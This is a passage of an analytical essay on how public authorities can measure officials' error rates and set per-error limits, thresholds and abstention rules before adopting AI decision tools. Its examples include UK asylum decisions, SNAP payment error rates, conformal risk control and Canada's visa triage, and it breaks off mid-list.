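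The markers themselves are a larger worry. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists who do the marking, and some units weren't carrying out these checks. Where they did, only 98 of 258 checks on decisions, or 38%, had a satisfactory result. Suppose the markers catch a share *s* of the wrong decisions and mistakenly fail a share *f* of the right ones. If they report a share *r* as wrong, the true share is

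$$\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

With *r* at 6.1%, the true rate would be about 12% if markers caught only half of the wrong decisions and never failed a right one. It would be about 3% if they caught every wrong decision but also failed 3% of the right ones. Both figures are well outside the interval, and without double-marking nobody can tell which is closer to the true rate.

A marker also sees only the file. In the same period, 36% of sampled interviews were unsatisfactory, and inspectors saw cases where officers had asked applicants to limit their answers. If nobody asked about a brother's arrest, it won't be in the file, and the refusal can look correct.

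The inspectors and the Home Office couldn't even agree on the satisfactory share. The Home Office's own analysis gave 62% for the same twelve months, against the inspectors' 54%. Chance would explain a difference of a couple of points at most. Tuckett could not reconcile the two and suspects the quality of the data. (An internal review had found problems with the records after a change of software.)

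The choice of label can change the figure much more. According to the immigration blog post *A quick one from me on the stats*, the Home Office now publishes everything from QS1 to QS4 as "correct". The same marks can therefore be reported as 94% correct or 54% satisfactory, and a vendor could make its system look better by comparing it with the lower figure. The two measures can also show different trends. Between the year to March 2024 and the year to October 2025, the satisfactory share rose from 45% to 54%, while the share marked wrong fell only from 6.5% to 6.1%.

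This is also not quite a baseline of officials working without AI. The Home Office had given every unit its policy search tool by July 2025, and 95 of the 252 decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey question had used it. Thirty-eight had used other AI tools, and inspectors found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. An authority that wants a baseline without AI should measure it before staff start using AI tools.

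### The 37 doubtful grants

In August and September 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team examined 47 of a group of 348 decisions to grant asylum. It found that 37 of the 47 (79%) had too little evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. *Großbritannien*, in the Austrian magazine ZurZeit, applies this result to the whole country and reports that the decision was "probably wrong" in 80% of about 34,500 grants in 2025, which would be some 27,600 decisions.

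The main objection is that Tuckett does not explain how the team chose the 47 files, or how the 348 compare with the tens of thousands of other grants. A team following up a suspicion, or looking at one sort of case, would find more bad files than a random draw would. The small sample matters less. If the team had drawn 47 files at random from all grants, the true share would probably lie between 65% and 88%, which would still be a scandal. Tuckett calls the work "only one limited exercise" and draws a wider conclusion only if other checks find the same.

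If a file contains too little evidence to support a grant, that doesn't mean the person was ineligible. The officer may have failed to ask the questions that would have proved a genuine claim. In that case, the decision was poorly made, but granting the claim was still the correct outcome.

The routine sample also suggests a much lower figure. ZurZeit puts grants at 42% of decisions. If 79% of those were wrong, wrongful grants alone would make up a third of all decisions, but the routine markers judged 6% of all decisions wrong. Even if all the wrong decisions were grants, only about 15% of grants would be wrong.

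The Chief Casework Team may still be right, as it may be stricter than the routine markers, and perhaps better. The Home Office could find out cheaply by having both groups mark the same randomly chosen grants. It has good reason to, because successful applicants don't appeal, so a wrongful grant may never come to light any other way.

### When only some decisions get a second look

Many apparent baselines for human error rest on cases that somebody had a reason to reopen. For example, when a young asylum seeker has no reliable documents and border officials doubt that he is a child, they make a first decision about his age from his appearance and demeanour. If he later approaches a local council, or a lawyer or charity refers him, social workers may assess him more fully.

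The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) gives results for people first assessed between July and December 2025, mostly by officials at the border. The first assessment classed 1,885 of them as adults, and 949 of these went on to a further assessment. By April 2026, 326 had been found to be children, 377 were still waiting, and the other 246 had evidently been confirmed as adults.

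The share of mistakes depends on what one assumes about the people without a second result.

| Assumption | Share of the 1,885 who were children |
|---|---|
| Nobody else was a child | 17% |
| The pending cases turn out like the decided ones, and nobody else was a child | 29% |
| Everyone else would turn out like the decided cases | 57% |

News reports mostly used the 17%, which counts everyone who never had a second assessment as correctly assessed. Some of them may be children who didn't know they could challenge the result. The 57% is biased upwards, because people with a strong case are more likely to seek reassessment and to find someone who will help them. Some of those classed as adults had also admitted to being over 18, and few of them would have asked for a second assessment.

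EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics* gives another figure, from the Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity. The charity asked 85 councils about young people who had been placed in adult accommodation or detention and then referred to children's services during 2025. Of the 1,454 whose assessments were complete, 755 (52%) were children. This sample is also selective, since it includes only people who had been referred.

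The second assessment can also be wrong. The Home Office acknowledges that no technique can determine age precisely, and it warns against comparing border decisions directly with those of social workers, who have more time and information. Still, a random sample would remove the worst of the problem. If social workers fully assessed 200 of the 1,885 at random, whether or not anyone had complained, the result would apply to the whole group. This would be expensive, because a full council assessment takes up to six to eight weeks on average.

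Appeals cover only some refusals and no approvals. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) collects 12,375 American decisions on appeals by workers who had sought permanent residence, either for extraordinary ability or because their work served the national interest. The appeals office reversed 54.4% of the cases from the California service centre and 36.0% of those from Vermont. Because of how appeals are selected, this gap alone does not show that officials in California make about 50% more mistakes.

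Suppose two centres each refuse 10,000 people and get 500 of those refusals wrong. At the first, lawyers take on only promising cases, so 400 wrongly refused and 400 rightly refused people appeal. At the second, nearly everyone with a grievance appeals, so all 500 wrongly refused people do, along with 2,000 others. If the appeals office always decides correctly, it reverses 50% of the refusals appealed from the first centre and 20% of those from the second, even though both centres wrongly refused the same number of people.

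Afsharrad doesn't define "reversal", but the reversal rates of 36% to 54% look more like rates of disagreement with the official's reasoning than rates of changed outcomes. Across the whole dataset, the appeals office disagreed with the official at least in part in 41.5% of decisions, but upheld the appeal or sent the case back in only 13.3%.

British appeals raise the same difficulty. Judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5% of them, or about 5,600, according to ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom*. *A quick one from me on the stats* contrasts a similar percentage with the Home Office's figure of 6% for incorrect decisions and finds the 6% unrealistically generous. That may be right, but the two figures conflict less than they seem to. In the year to June 2026, 115,872 people received an initial decision, according to the immigration law service EIN, and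 with a grant rate of 38%, about 72,000 were refused. On a rough comparison, successful appeals amount to about 8% of a year's refusals.

The true rate of wrongful refusals could be higher, because the Home Office also withdrew many refusals before a hearing and some wrongly refused people never appeal. It could also be lower, because a judge may allow an appeal on evidence the official never had. Appeals help identify the kinds of mistakes officials make and correct some of them, but they can't establish how often officials make them.

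### The argument from human error

Coglianese would judge machines against human officials rather than an ideal decision-maker, and he sees officials' mistakes as a strong reason to consider automation. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) begins with the familiar weaknesses of human judgment. Officials get tired, forget things, favour information that confirms what they already believe and sometimes treat people differently because of race or sex. Groups often make these tendencies worse. In the American disability benefit system, results differ markedly from one official to another.

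For some tasks, algorithms predict better than people. They cite an estimate that machine learning could reduce pretrial jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. They add that a faulty algorithm may be easier to correct than a large staff is to retrain. (Retraining can be hard in the asylum units, where 42% of decision-makers left in a year, typically after about 11 months.) In their view, a tool therefore need not be perfect, "just better than the status quo".

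Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, applies the argument to immigration, where studies have documented how much adjudicators disagree over similar cases. He thinks AI with proper safeguards could protect applicants from prejudice and political pressure, but accepts that a system that decides many more cases, and faster, may be a problem even if people are flawed too.

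An authority that rejected a tool for mistakes its officials make more often would leave applicants worse off. But this argument has conditions, which its supporters tend to cite less often. Coglianese and Lai would rule out automation where the goal is too vague to state mathematically, or where the data don't represent the people concerned. An authority also can't claim that a tool makes fewer errors than its officials unless it knows their error rate to within a factor of two.

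A poor human baseline doesn't justify adopting a tool that is only slightly better. Tuckett connects the weak asylum decisions with the Home Office's own choices. It recruited more than 800 decision-makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, shortened their training and pressed them for output. Between July 2019 and December 2020, by contrast, the asylum units met the 75% target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. The comparison is loose because the Home Office changed its scoring method in 2022. If a department compared tools only with its current staff, neglecting the staff would make the tools easier to justify. The proper comparison is with whatever else the same money would buy, such as longer interviews or a second reader.

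Totals can also hide a bad exchange. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and tries a new tool.

| | Officials alone | Officials with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 300 | 450 |
| Wrongful grants | 300 | 50 |
| All wrong decisions | 600 | 500 |

The error rate falls from 6% to 5% because there are 250 fewer wrongful grants, but 150 more people who need protection are refused it, and the drop in wrongful grants does not help them. Coglianese and Lai agree that the stakes matter, and would accept a few more mistakes in sorting letters but not in spotting dangers on an oil rig. An authority therefore needs to know how often its officers make each kind of error before it can set a limit for each.

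Comparing the machine with the official also leaves out how the official uses its advice, because a decision support tool doesn't replace the official. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how accurate the tool is, whether it beats an unaided human, and what happens when a human decides with its advice. A tool can do well on the first two without improving any decisions. In criminal courts, they find that studies comparing algorithms with people have mixed results, and that the algorithms' advice has at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

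A decision-support tool can add its own mistakes to those officials already make. Suppose officials are wrong in 6% of cases. A summarising tool helps them correct one in ten of those mistakes, but misleads them in 2% of the cases they would have decided correctly. The error rate rises to 7.3%. The risk is plausible, since 45 of the 203 summaries that the Home Office checked after introducing its asylum summariser failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

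Officers and software may also misjudge the same people. The Home Office plans to start using software in 2027 that estimates age from a photograph, and the 17% figure for border decisions has become part of the debate about it. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* describes American government tests of an algorithm from the chosen supplier, Cognitec. In all four sets of images, the algorithm classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as over 18. The Week's *The UK’s AI experiment on children seeking asylum* reports the Home Office's response that the software will only give officers additional information and won't overrule them. But an officer who already takes a tired 16-year-old for an adult would have less reason to reconsider if the software made the same mistake.

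## Set a limit for each kind of error

Once an authority knows how often its officials err, it can decide how many errors it will accept when they use the tool. Its *error tolerance* for a given kind of error is the rate above which it must change or stop the process. It needs a separate limit for each kind of error, because a single rate would count a misspelt village name the same as a missing account of torture.

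### Writing the limits

The first step is to list what can go wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes how often a failure happens, how much harm it does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Studies of AI tools for legal work have measured how often particular tools fail, but not the harm or the likelihood of catching the failure in time. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, so they should have a stricter limit where the harm would be the same.

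The next step is to class the errors by consequence. The Home Office's labels (minor, significant and critical) serve well enough.

Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants need separate limits, and each limit needs a stated denominator. In the imaginary visa office, officers wrongly refused 950 of the 95,000 eligible applicants, so an eligible applicant's risk of refusal was 1%. But the office made only 5,450 refusals in total, so the chance that a given refusal was wrong was 17%. An office with a limit of "2% wrongful refusals" would meet it by the first measure and exceed it by the second.

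An office can also meet an overall limit while treating one group badly. If speakers of a rare language make up 5% of eligible applicants, and the office wrongly refuses 20% of them but only 1% of everyone else eligible, its overall rate of wrongful refusal is 1.95%. The same limit should therefore apply within each group that the tool might serve worse, such as people of one nationality or people interviewed through an interpreter.

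Finally, staff need to know what happens when the rate goes over the limit. An asylum office with a summarising tool might write something like this (the figures are only illustrations):

| Error | Class | Limit, overall and in each group | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary gets an irrelevant detail wrong | Minor | 10% of summaries | The supplier corrects it in the next version |
| The summary blurs a relevant fact, so the official has to search for it | Significant | 3% of summaries | Officials stop using the tool for that type of case |
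| The summary omits or reverses a fact that could change the outcome | Critical | 0.5% of summaries | The office stops using the tool |
| An official who used the tool wrongly refuses | Critical | Below the rate without the tool | The office stops using the tool |
| An official who used the tool wrongly grants | Critical | At most one point above the rate without the tool | The office investigates within a month |

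The last two limits differ because this office thinks a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant. The office can work out how far apart the two limits should be.

### The cost rule

Let *R* be the harm of a wrongful refusal, *G* the harm of a wrongful grant, and *p* the probability that an applicant is ineligible. A refusal is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*R*. A grant is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected harm is *pG*. Refusing does less expected harm only if (1 − *p*)*R* is smaller than *pG*, which rearranges to

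$$p > \frac{R}{R+G}$$

If *R* is ten times *G*, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

| Harm of a wrongful refusal compared with a wrongful grant | Refuse only if the probability of ineligibility exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 67% |
| 5 times as bad | 83% |
| 10 times as bad | 91% |
| 20 times as bad | 95% |
| 100 times as bad | 99% |

Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, but the threshold moves less and less as the ratio grows. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 raises the threshold by only four percentage points, although it nearly halves the doubt allowed in a refusal. Any threshold implies a choice of ratio. A supplier who leaves the software at a 50% threshold has, probably without consulting anyone, treated the two mistakes as equally bad.

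The rule also helps in judging a whole process. If an office refused applicants only when refusal was more than 91% likely to be correct, and its probabilities were well calibrated, fewer than one refusal in eleven would be wrongful. At the imaginary visa office, 17% of refusals are wrongful, or about one in six. So if its managers think a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful approval, they are refusing people they should not.

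The same ratio determines whether to accept a tool that reduces one kind of error but increases another. The tool in the last section's example added 150 wrongful refusals and removed 250 wrongful grants, so it reduces total harm only if a wrongful refusal is less than 1.67 times as bad as a wrongful grant (250 divided by 150).

The threshold for a tool that flags files should depend on how the harm of a false flag compares with the harm of a missed case. If an officer spends another ten minutes reading each flagged file, a low threshold does little damage. If a flag stops someone's payments, the harm of a false flag comes close to *R*, and the threshold should be higher.

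### Reversibility and delay

*R* depends on what happens after the refusal as well as on what the person was refused. Let *c* be the chance that someone corrects the mistake, *t* the months this takes, *d* the harm of each month's wait, and *L* the harm if nobody ever corrects it. Then

$$R = c\,d\,t + (1-c)L$$

Suppose a benefit office counts a wrongful grant as 1 unit of harm, a month without money as 1 and a permanent wrongful refusal as 20. If appeals correct 90% of wrongful refusals within two months, *R* is 3.8 and the threshold is 79%. If appeals correct only half of them and take a year, *R* is 16 and the threshold is 94%. A growing backlog at the tribunal can therefore make a tool unacceptable even if its accuracy stays the same.

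When a state returns someone to torture, *c* is close to zero and *L* is enormous. *G* deserves the same scrutiny. An agency can stop a wrongly granted benefit at the next review, but it may be unable to undo the harm of admitting someone dangerous.

### A limit written into law

American food assistance is a rare case in which legislators set a numerical limit on errors. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) reports that the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in fiscal year 2025. States run the program, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits.

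Each state reviews a random sample of households, about 1,000 a year according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from the association of state agencies. Federal reviewers then recheck some of them. The *payment error rate* is

$$\frac{\text{overpayments} + \text{underpayments}}{\text{all benefits paid}}$$

Reviewers leave small errors out of the error rate. The tolerance was $5 a month until 1999 and is $58 for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program. Payments to ineligible households count as errors whatever their size. States must still report and correct the small errors, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2025) points out, so the tolerance affects only the error rate.

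USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, down from 10.93% the year before. State rates ranged from about 2.5% in South Dakota to 23% in Alaska, and only nine states were below 6%. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026) reports that overpayments are about seven times as common as underpayments. But its subheading, that more than a tenth of benefits went to people who didn't qualify, is wrong because the rate also includes underpayments and excess payments to people who did qualify.

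The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made the rate expensive. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits themselves:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For California, 15% would be about $1.9 billion a year. In the first year, states may use their 2025 or 2026 rate, whichever is better. States above roughly 13.33% can postpone payment by up to two years, so a state at 14% may temporarily owe nothing while a state at 13% owes the maximum. Congress may delay the whole scheme. In late November 2026, the Republican chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee was proposing a one-year delay and its senior Democrat a delay of at least two years, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026).

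The bands are narrow for such a small sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found an average standard error of 1.1 points. A typical 95% interval is therefore about 4.4 points wide, while the bands are two points wide. Illinois had an error rate of 9.91% in 2023, and a new sample would have put it in the 10% cost-share band about half the time and in the 15% band nearly as often. Bauer and Schanzenbach conclude that the band a state falls into is largely random. This may be an overstatement, since Corinth found that states' 2024 rates account for 76% of the variation in their 2025 rates. Still, a state with a fairly stable rate can cross a boundary by chance.

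SNAP's older penalties allow for this by applying only if the lower end of a state's interval exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years running. This gives the agency the benefit of statistical doubt. An authority deciding whether to use a new tool should instead give applicants the benefit of the doubt, by requiring the *upper* end of the interval to be below the limit.

### What the payment error rate leaves out

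If a state wrongly turns away an eligible family, reviewers have no payment to check, so the mistake isn't counted in the rate. USDA measures such mistakes separately. In 2023, 44.5% of denials, terminations and suspensions had some fault, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Many of the faults were unclear notices or missed deadlines, but in 17% of cases the decision itself was wrong.

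This second rate has no effect on what a state pays. Utah was among the nine states with a payment error rate below 6% in 2025, yet 67% of its denials and terminations had a fault in 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

Corinth shows that enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the current rate, so states can't count on lowering their rates by turning people away at random. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $300 each and makes $30,000 of errors, a rate of 10%. If it wrongly removes 100 households that it was paying correctly, the same errors are spread over $270,000 and the rate rises to 11.1%. If it instead wrongly removes 100 eligible households whose irregular wages led to $12,000 of the errors, the rate falls to 6.7% and the state's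 share of the cost drops from 15% to 5%. The people most at risk are therefore those whose circumstances are hard to verify.

The formula also produces a higher error rate for an underpayment than for an overpayment of the same size. If a state owes its only household $300 and pays $400, the error rate is 100/400, or 25%. If it pays $200, the rate is 100/200, or 50%. An overpayment of up to $58 to an eligible household lowers the rate, because it increases the benefits paid without counting as an error. Corinth considers it unclear whether Congress knows that the formula penalises underpayments more. The bias favours recipients, but it may not come from anyone weighing the harm of underpayments against that of overpayments.

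Arizona shows how a state may respond. Its caseload halved between June 2025 and April 2026. The head of the state agency said it had demanded more documents to reduce its error rate and that this had led to significant backlogs, according to KGOU's *'I have to eat,' Arizonans adjust to huge cuts to food stamps* (2026). He also acknowledged that some people who lost benefits were probably eligible, according to Fischer's *Some people who lost SNAP benefits may have been eligible* (2026). Meanwhile, the state's error rate fell from 10.80% to a preliminary 6.48%, according to *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* from the Cato Institute, which supports the new charges. Arizona had also begun checking incomes continuously against wage data, which should have made payments more accurate. The payment error rate can't show how much of the improvement came from better checks and how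 much from losing eligible people.

Other states responded in less worrying ways. Indiana, for instance, funded 65 positions for a team that reviews extra cases before payment. The charges also may not have caused the national fall in caseloads, since the same Act tightened work requirements. Corinth compared states by how much they stood to gain from a lower rate. Caseloads fell by an average of 9.0% in the states with the strongest incentive, excluding Arizona, and by about 7% in the others. The difference is modest, but he warns that this comparison could not detect an effect common to all states.

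If an authority limits only wrong payments, the supplier of a tool has the same incentive. The supplier could meet the limit by flagging everyone with irregular wages for extra documents, and applicants who gave up would not appear in the results. A limit on wrongful refusals prevents this only if reviewers also sample refused and abandoned applications, and if exceeding it has consequences as serious as exceeding the limit on wrong payments.

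### Can a rate excuse an error against one person?

Suppose that 92% of visa applicants with a certain nationality, age and income are ineligible. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, the cost rule refuses them all, including the 8% who qualify. An eligible woman among them could fairly complain that the office refused her because of other people.

Philosophers of law have long argued about cases like hers. In an example made famous by L. Jonathan Cohen in the 1970s, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, knowing nothing else about him. He is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, which seems to meet the civil standard of proof, yet few people think he should lose. Massachusetts's highest court took a similar view in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A driver had turned to avoid an oncoming bus and hit a parked car.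 Only one company was licensed to run a bus line on that street, but the court held that the odds alone did not prove the bus was the company's.

Many people would still object if 990 of the 1,000 had sneaked in, so the slim 50.1% majority isn't the only problem. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the evidence must be causally connected to what this particular person did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested asking whether the evidence would have been different if he had paid. A witness who saw him climb the fence would probably have had nothing to report, but the count of empty-handed spectators would have been practically the same. They add that if such counts were enough, he would have had little reason to buy a ticket. The visa applicant is in the same position, because she meets the conditions but this makes no difference to her score.

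Defenders of statistical evidence reply that every procedure has an error rate. Frederick Schauer, among others, has argued that evidence that seems specific to one person also rests on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness partly because people who stand that close in good light are usually right. An office that gives its officials one hour per file instead of two has accepted the mistakes that the second hour would have prevented. If the office does not write down a limit, those mistakes still happen, and nobody is accountable for how many there are.

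This is a convincing reason to set limits, but not to refuse the woman. Setting a limit means choosing between procedures before anyone knows whom the mistakes will hurt, whereas a refusal is a decision about one person, who can expect it to rest on something that would have been different if she had been ineligible. SNAP makes a small version of this distinction by leaving a $40 underpayment out of a state's error rate while still requiring the state to correct it.

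The objection therefore applies most strongly to risk scores. An official can reasonably use a score to decide which documents to check, but it shouldn't be a ground for refusal, however far above the threshold it is. A summary that omits a paragraph fails differently, because it misinforms the official about the applicant's own evidence. The defence of limits also depends on the office not knowing whom the mistakes will hurt. If it can predict that they will fall on people who are paid in cash, those people have a complaint that a good overall rate does not resolve.

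### Giving refugees the benefit of the doubt

Probabilities are easier to defend when officials use them in a person's favour. *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims* (Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris, 2020) proposes a similar use. Officials who decide refugee claims may be more certain of their conclusions than the evidence allows. A properly used model gives the most likely answer and a measure of its uncertainty, which would usually be large because data on refugee claims are so sparse. Seeing that uncertainty might make officials less confident.

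Whether making doubt more visible would help refugees depends on how the law resolves it. The three compare the problem to deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 70% chance of rain, which also depends on how much one minds getting wet. They argue that countries generally resolve doubt against the claimant, so showing it more clearly would only lead to more wrongful refusals. If the law resolved doubt in the claimant's favour, the same information would prevent some of them.

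Suppose an official is 95% sure that a man is not a refugee, but becomes only 70% sure after seeing the model's output. Under the rule that requires 91% confidence to refuse, she would now grant his claim. Another official is 80% sure that a claimant is a refugee, and his confidence falls to 45% after he sees the output. If the claimant has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, he would now refuse it. British asylum law now applies that standard to the first part of the test and a lower one to the risk of future persecution, so a model that displays doubt could hurt a claimant at the first stage and help her at the second.

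A lower standard of proof may not be enough, either. Evans Cameron and colleagues use the term *error burden* for the harm that uncertainty does to one side. If 51% of mistakes favour claimants, the system favours them overall, but the other 49% still go against them. And if the law requires evidence that refugees can rarely obtain, an official may have no doubt about refusing them.

It is unclear where the model's probabilities would come from. Evans Cameron and colleagues present the idea as a thought experiment under ideal conditions and acknowledge that relevant data are often missing. Without known right answers, developers would probably have to train the model on past decisions. Its uncertainty would then reflect how much officials disagree about similar claims, which is useful to know but isn't the same as uncertainty about the danger. If the model were very uncertain about nearly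 everyone, the law's rule on doubt would decide most claims, and the model would add little.

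## Decide which cases the tool may handle

A tool that exceeds its error limit on the whole caseload may still be accurate enough for part of it. An authority can let the tool *abstain* from difficult cases, which then go to an official without any output from the tool. It can also limit the tool to decisions in one direction, for example by letting it approve applications but never refuse them. Canada's visa triage does both.

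### Letting the tool abstain

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the tool does not abstain. If a tool accepts *A* of *N* cases and gets *W* of those wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A}{N} \qquad \text{error among accepted cases} = \frac{W}{A}$$

Many learned tools attach a confidence score to each output, and the authority chooses the score below which the tool abstains. An imaginary office with 100,000 applications might get these results:

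| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Tool's errors | Error among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8,000 | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 2,400 | 3% |
| 98% | 60% | 300 | 0.5% |
| 99.5% | 30% | 90 | 0.3% |

A higher threshold lowers the error rate here because the tool is wrong more often when its score is low. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, a higher threshold would only reduce coverage.

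A looser threshold can produce fewer errors overall than the strictest one, because officials also make mistakes on the files the tool leaves to them. Suppose officials err on 4% of the 60,000 easiest files and 9% of the other 40,000. Without the tool, they make 2,400 + 3,600 = 6,000 errors, or 6%. If the tool handles the easy files with an error rate of 0.5%, it makes 300 errors, and the total falls to 3,900.

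At the 99.5% threshold, 30,000 of the easy files go back to officials, who make about 1,200 errors on them, compared with the 210 the tool would have made, so the total rises to 4,890. At the 80% threshold, the tool takes on 20,000 of the hard files and makes 2,100 errors, compared with the roughly 1,800 officials would have made, so the total is 4,200. The office should therefore compare the tool with its officials on the files near the threshold, not on the whole caseload.

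These totals assume that the tool can recognise an easy file. Suppose instead that it gives some hard files high scores by mistake, that it approves every file it accepts, and that 30% of the applicants with those hard files are ineligible. For each hard file the tool accepts by mistake, an easy one goes to an official instead.

| Hard files misplaced among the 60,000 | Tool's errors | Officials' errors | Total |
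|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,600 | 3,900 |
| 5,000 | 1,775 | 3,350 | 5,125 |
| 10,000 | 3,250 | 3,100 | 6,350 |

The benefit disappears if about 8,600 files are misplaced, or one in seven of those the tool accepts. The confidence scores won't reveal these errors, because the tool used the same scores to accept the files. Someone has to check a random sample of the accepted files to estimate how many are misplaced.

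### A threshold with a guarantee

An office that picks whichever threshold did best on past files will tend to overrate the tool, because part of that success was luck. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that allows for this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, sets out the standard version, which an office could apply as follows:

1. Give each case a *loss* between 0 and 1. Here the loss is 1 if the tool accepts the case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise.
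2. Choose the highest acceptable average loss, α, say 0.5%.
3. Collect *n* finished cases with known right answers that the developers did not use for training. These are the calibration cases.
4. Add up the losses on those cases at each possible threshold θ.
5. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{total loss at } \theta}{n+1} \le \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 2,000 calibration cases, the tool may accept and get wrong at most 9 of them, whereas a plain 0.5% would allow 10. The formula in effect assumes that the tool will get the next case wrong. In return, the probability that the tool accepts the next case and errs on it is at most 0.5%, however poor the tool is. (A very poor tool would simply abstain on nearly everything.)

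The proof compares the real threshold with the one the office would choose if it already knew the answer to the next case, which is the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases within α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the office sets it by assuming the worst about the next case, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss on any case. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, its expected loss is therefore at most α.

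### When the guarantee fails

The proof needs a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. "Accepted and wrong" meets that condition, but the error rate among accepted cases does not. For example, a tool that accepts 1,000 cases with 10 errors has an error rate of 1%. If a higher threshold removes 200 correct cases, the rate rises to 1.25%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that, without this condition, the loss can exceed the target by almost any amount.

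A vendor could easily fail to distinguish the error rate across all cases from the error rate among the cases the tool accepts. If the tool is guaranteed to make errors in at most 0.5% of all cases, it could still be wrong in up to 0.83% of the cases it accepts when it accepts 60% of them, and in up to 5% when it accepts 10%.

Angelopoulos derives a correction for authorities that want to limit error among accepted cases. The office ranks the calibration cases by confidence and estimates *K*, the largest number of places the threshold would move if it removed any one case. For targets below 50%, the allowance is

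$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With 2,000 cases and an average *K* of 2, this is about 0.2 percentage points. He adds it directly to the target, but his inequality seems to require dividing it by the coverage first. At 60% coverage, the guaranteed limit would then be about 0.83% rather than 0.7%.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes another repair, which replaces each case's loss with the highest value it reaches at any stricter threshold. The repair is safe in general, but useless for controlling error among accepted cases. In Angelopoulos's formula, a correct case has a loss of α once the tool abstains on it, so after the repair every case has a loss of at least α. That leaves no room for the safety margin at any threshold, so the tool has to abstain on everything.

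The method also assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that the calibration cases and the next case were equally likely to come in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. After a coup in a country, for example, applications from there may look much like last year's while the right answers have changed. Calibrating only on files that were easy to mark would also break it. If past decisions serve as the right answers, the guarantee limits the tool's disagreement with officials, even where the officials were wrong.

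Even when the assumptions hold, the protection applies only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both new cases and the random choice of calibration cases, so an office with an unlucky sample may get a threshold that is too low. The average also combines everyone, so it can hide a much higher error rate in a small group.

The office could calibrate separately for such a group, but a target of 0.5% would require at least 199 marked cases from it. With exactly 199, a threshold would satisfy the formula only if the tool got none of the accepted cases wrong. With fewer, no threshold would satisfy it, and officials would have to decide all of the group's cases.

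### Approving but never refusing

Under *one-sided automation*, software may approve a case or pass it to an official, but may not refuse it. If the tool fails to recognise an eligible applicant, an official decides her case as before, and she loses at most some time. The only wrong decisions the tool can make are wrongful grants. This suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant. A benefit agency could similarly let software close a fraud enquiry but never suspend a payment.

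In the worked example, this does more good than the error totals show. If the tool approves all 60,000 easy files and only 300 approvals are wrong, then 59,700 of the applicants are eligible. Officials made 2,400 errors on the same files, of which at most 300 could have been wrongful grants. At least 2,100 were therefore wrongful refusals, and the tool removes all of them. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, the office might do less harm than before even with 10,000 misplaced files, when total errors exceed 6,000.

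### Canada's visa triage

The tool that Canada has used since 2018 for visitor visas (officially temporary resident visas) identifies only applications to approve, not ones to refuse. *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021) gives the government's account of the first model. Data scientists at IRCC, the immigration department, trained it on more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office had decided between 2015 and 2017. They looked for combinations of facts for which officers had almost always approved the application, and a senior officer reviewed the resulting rules.

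Tao (2025), in *Fair Process*, adds details from internal documents that he and others obtained through access-to-information requests. The model is a decision tree, which asks a series of either-or questions about the facts on file. The version for China had five rules for identifying the simplest applications and 159 for sorting the others. An application goes through these steps:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications, such as those from people travelling with a child, and send them straight to an officer.
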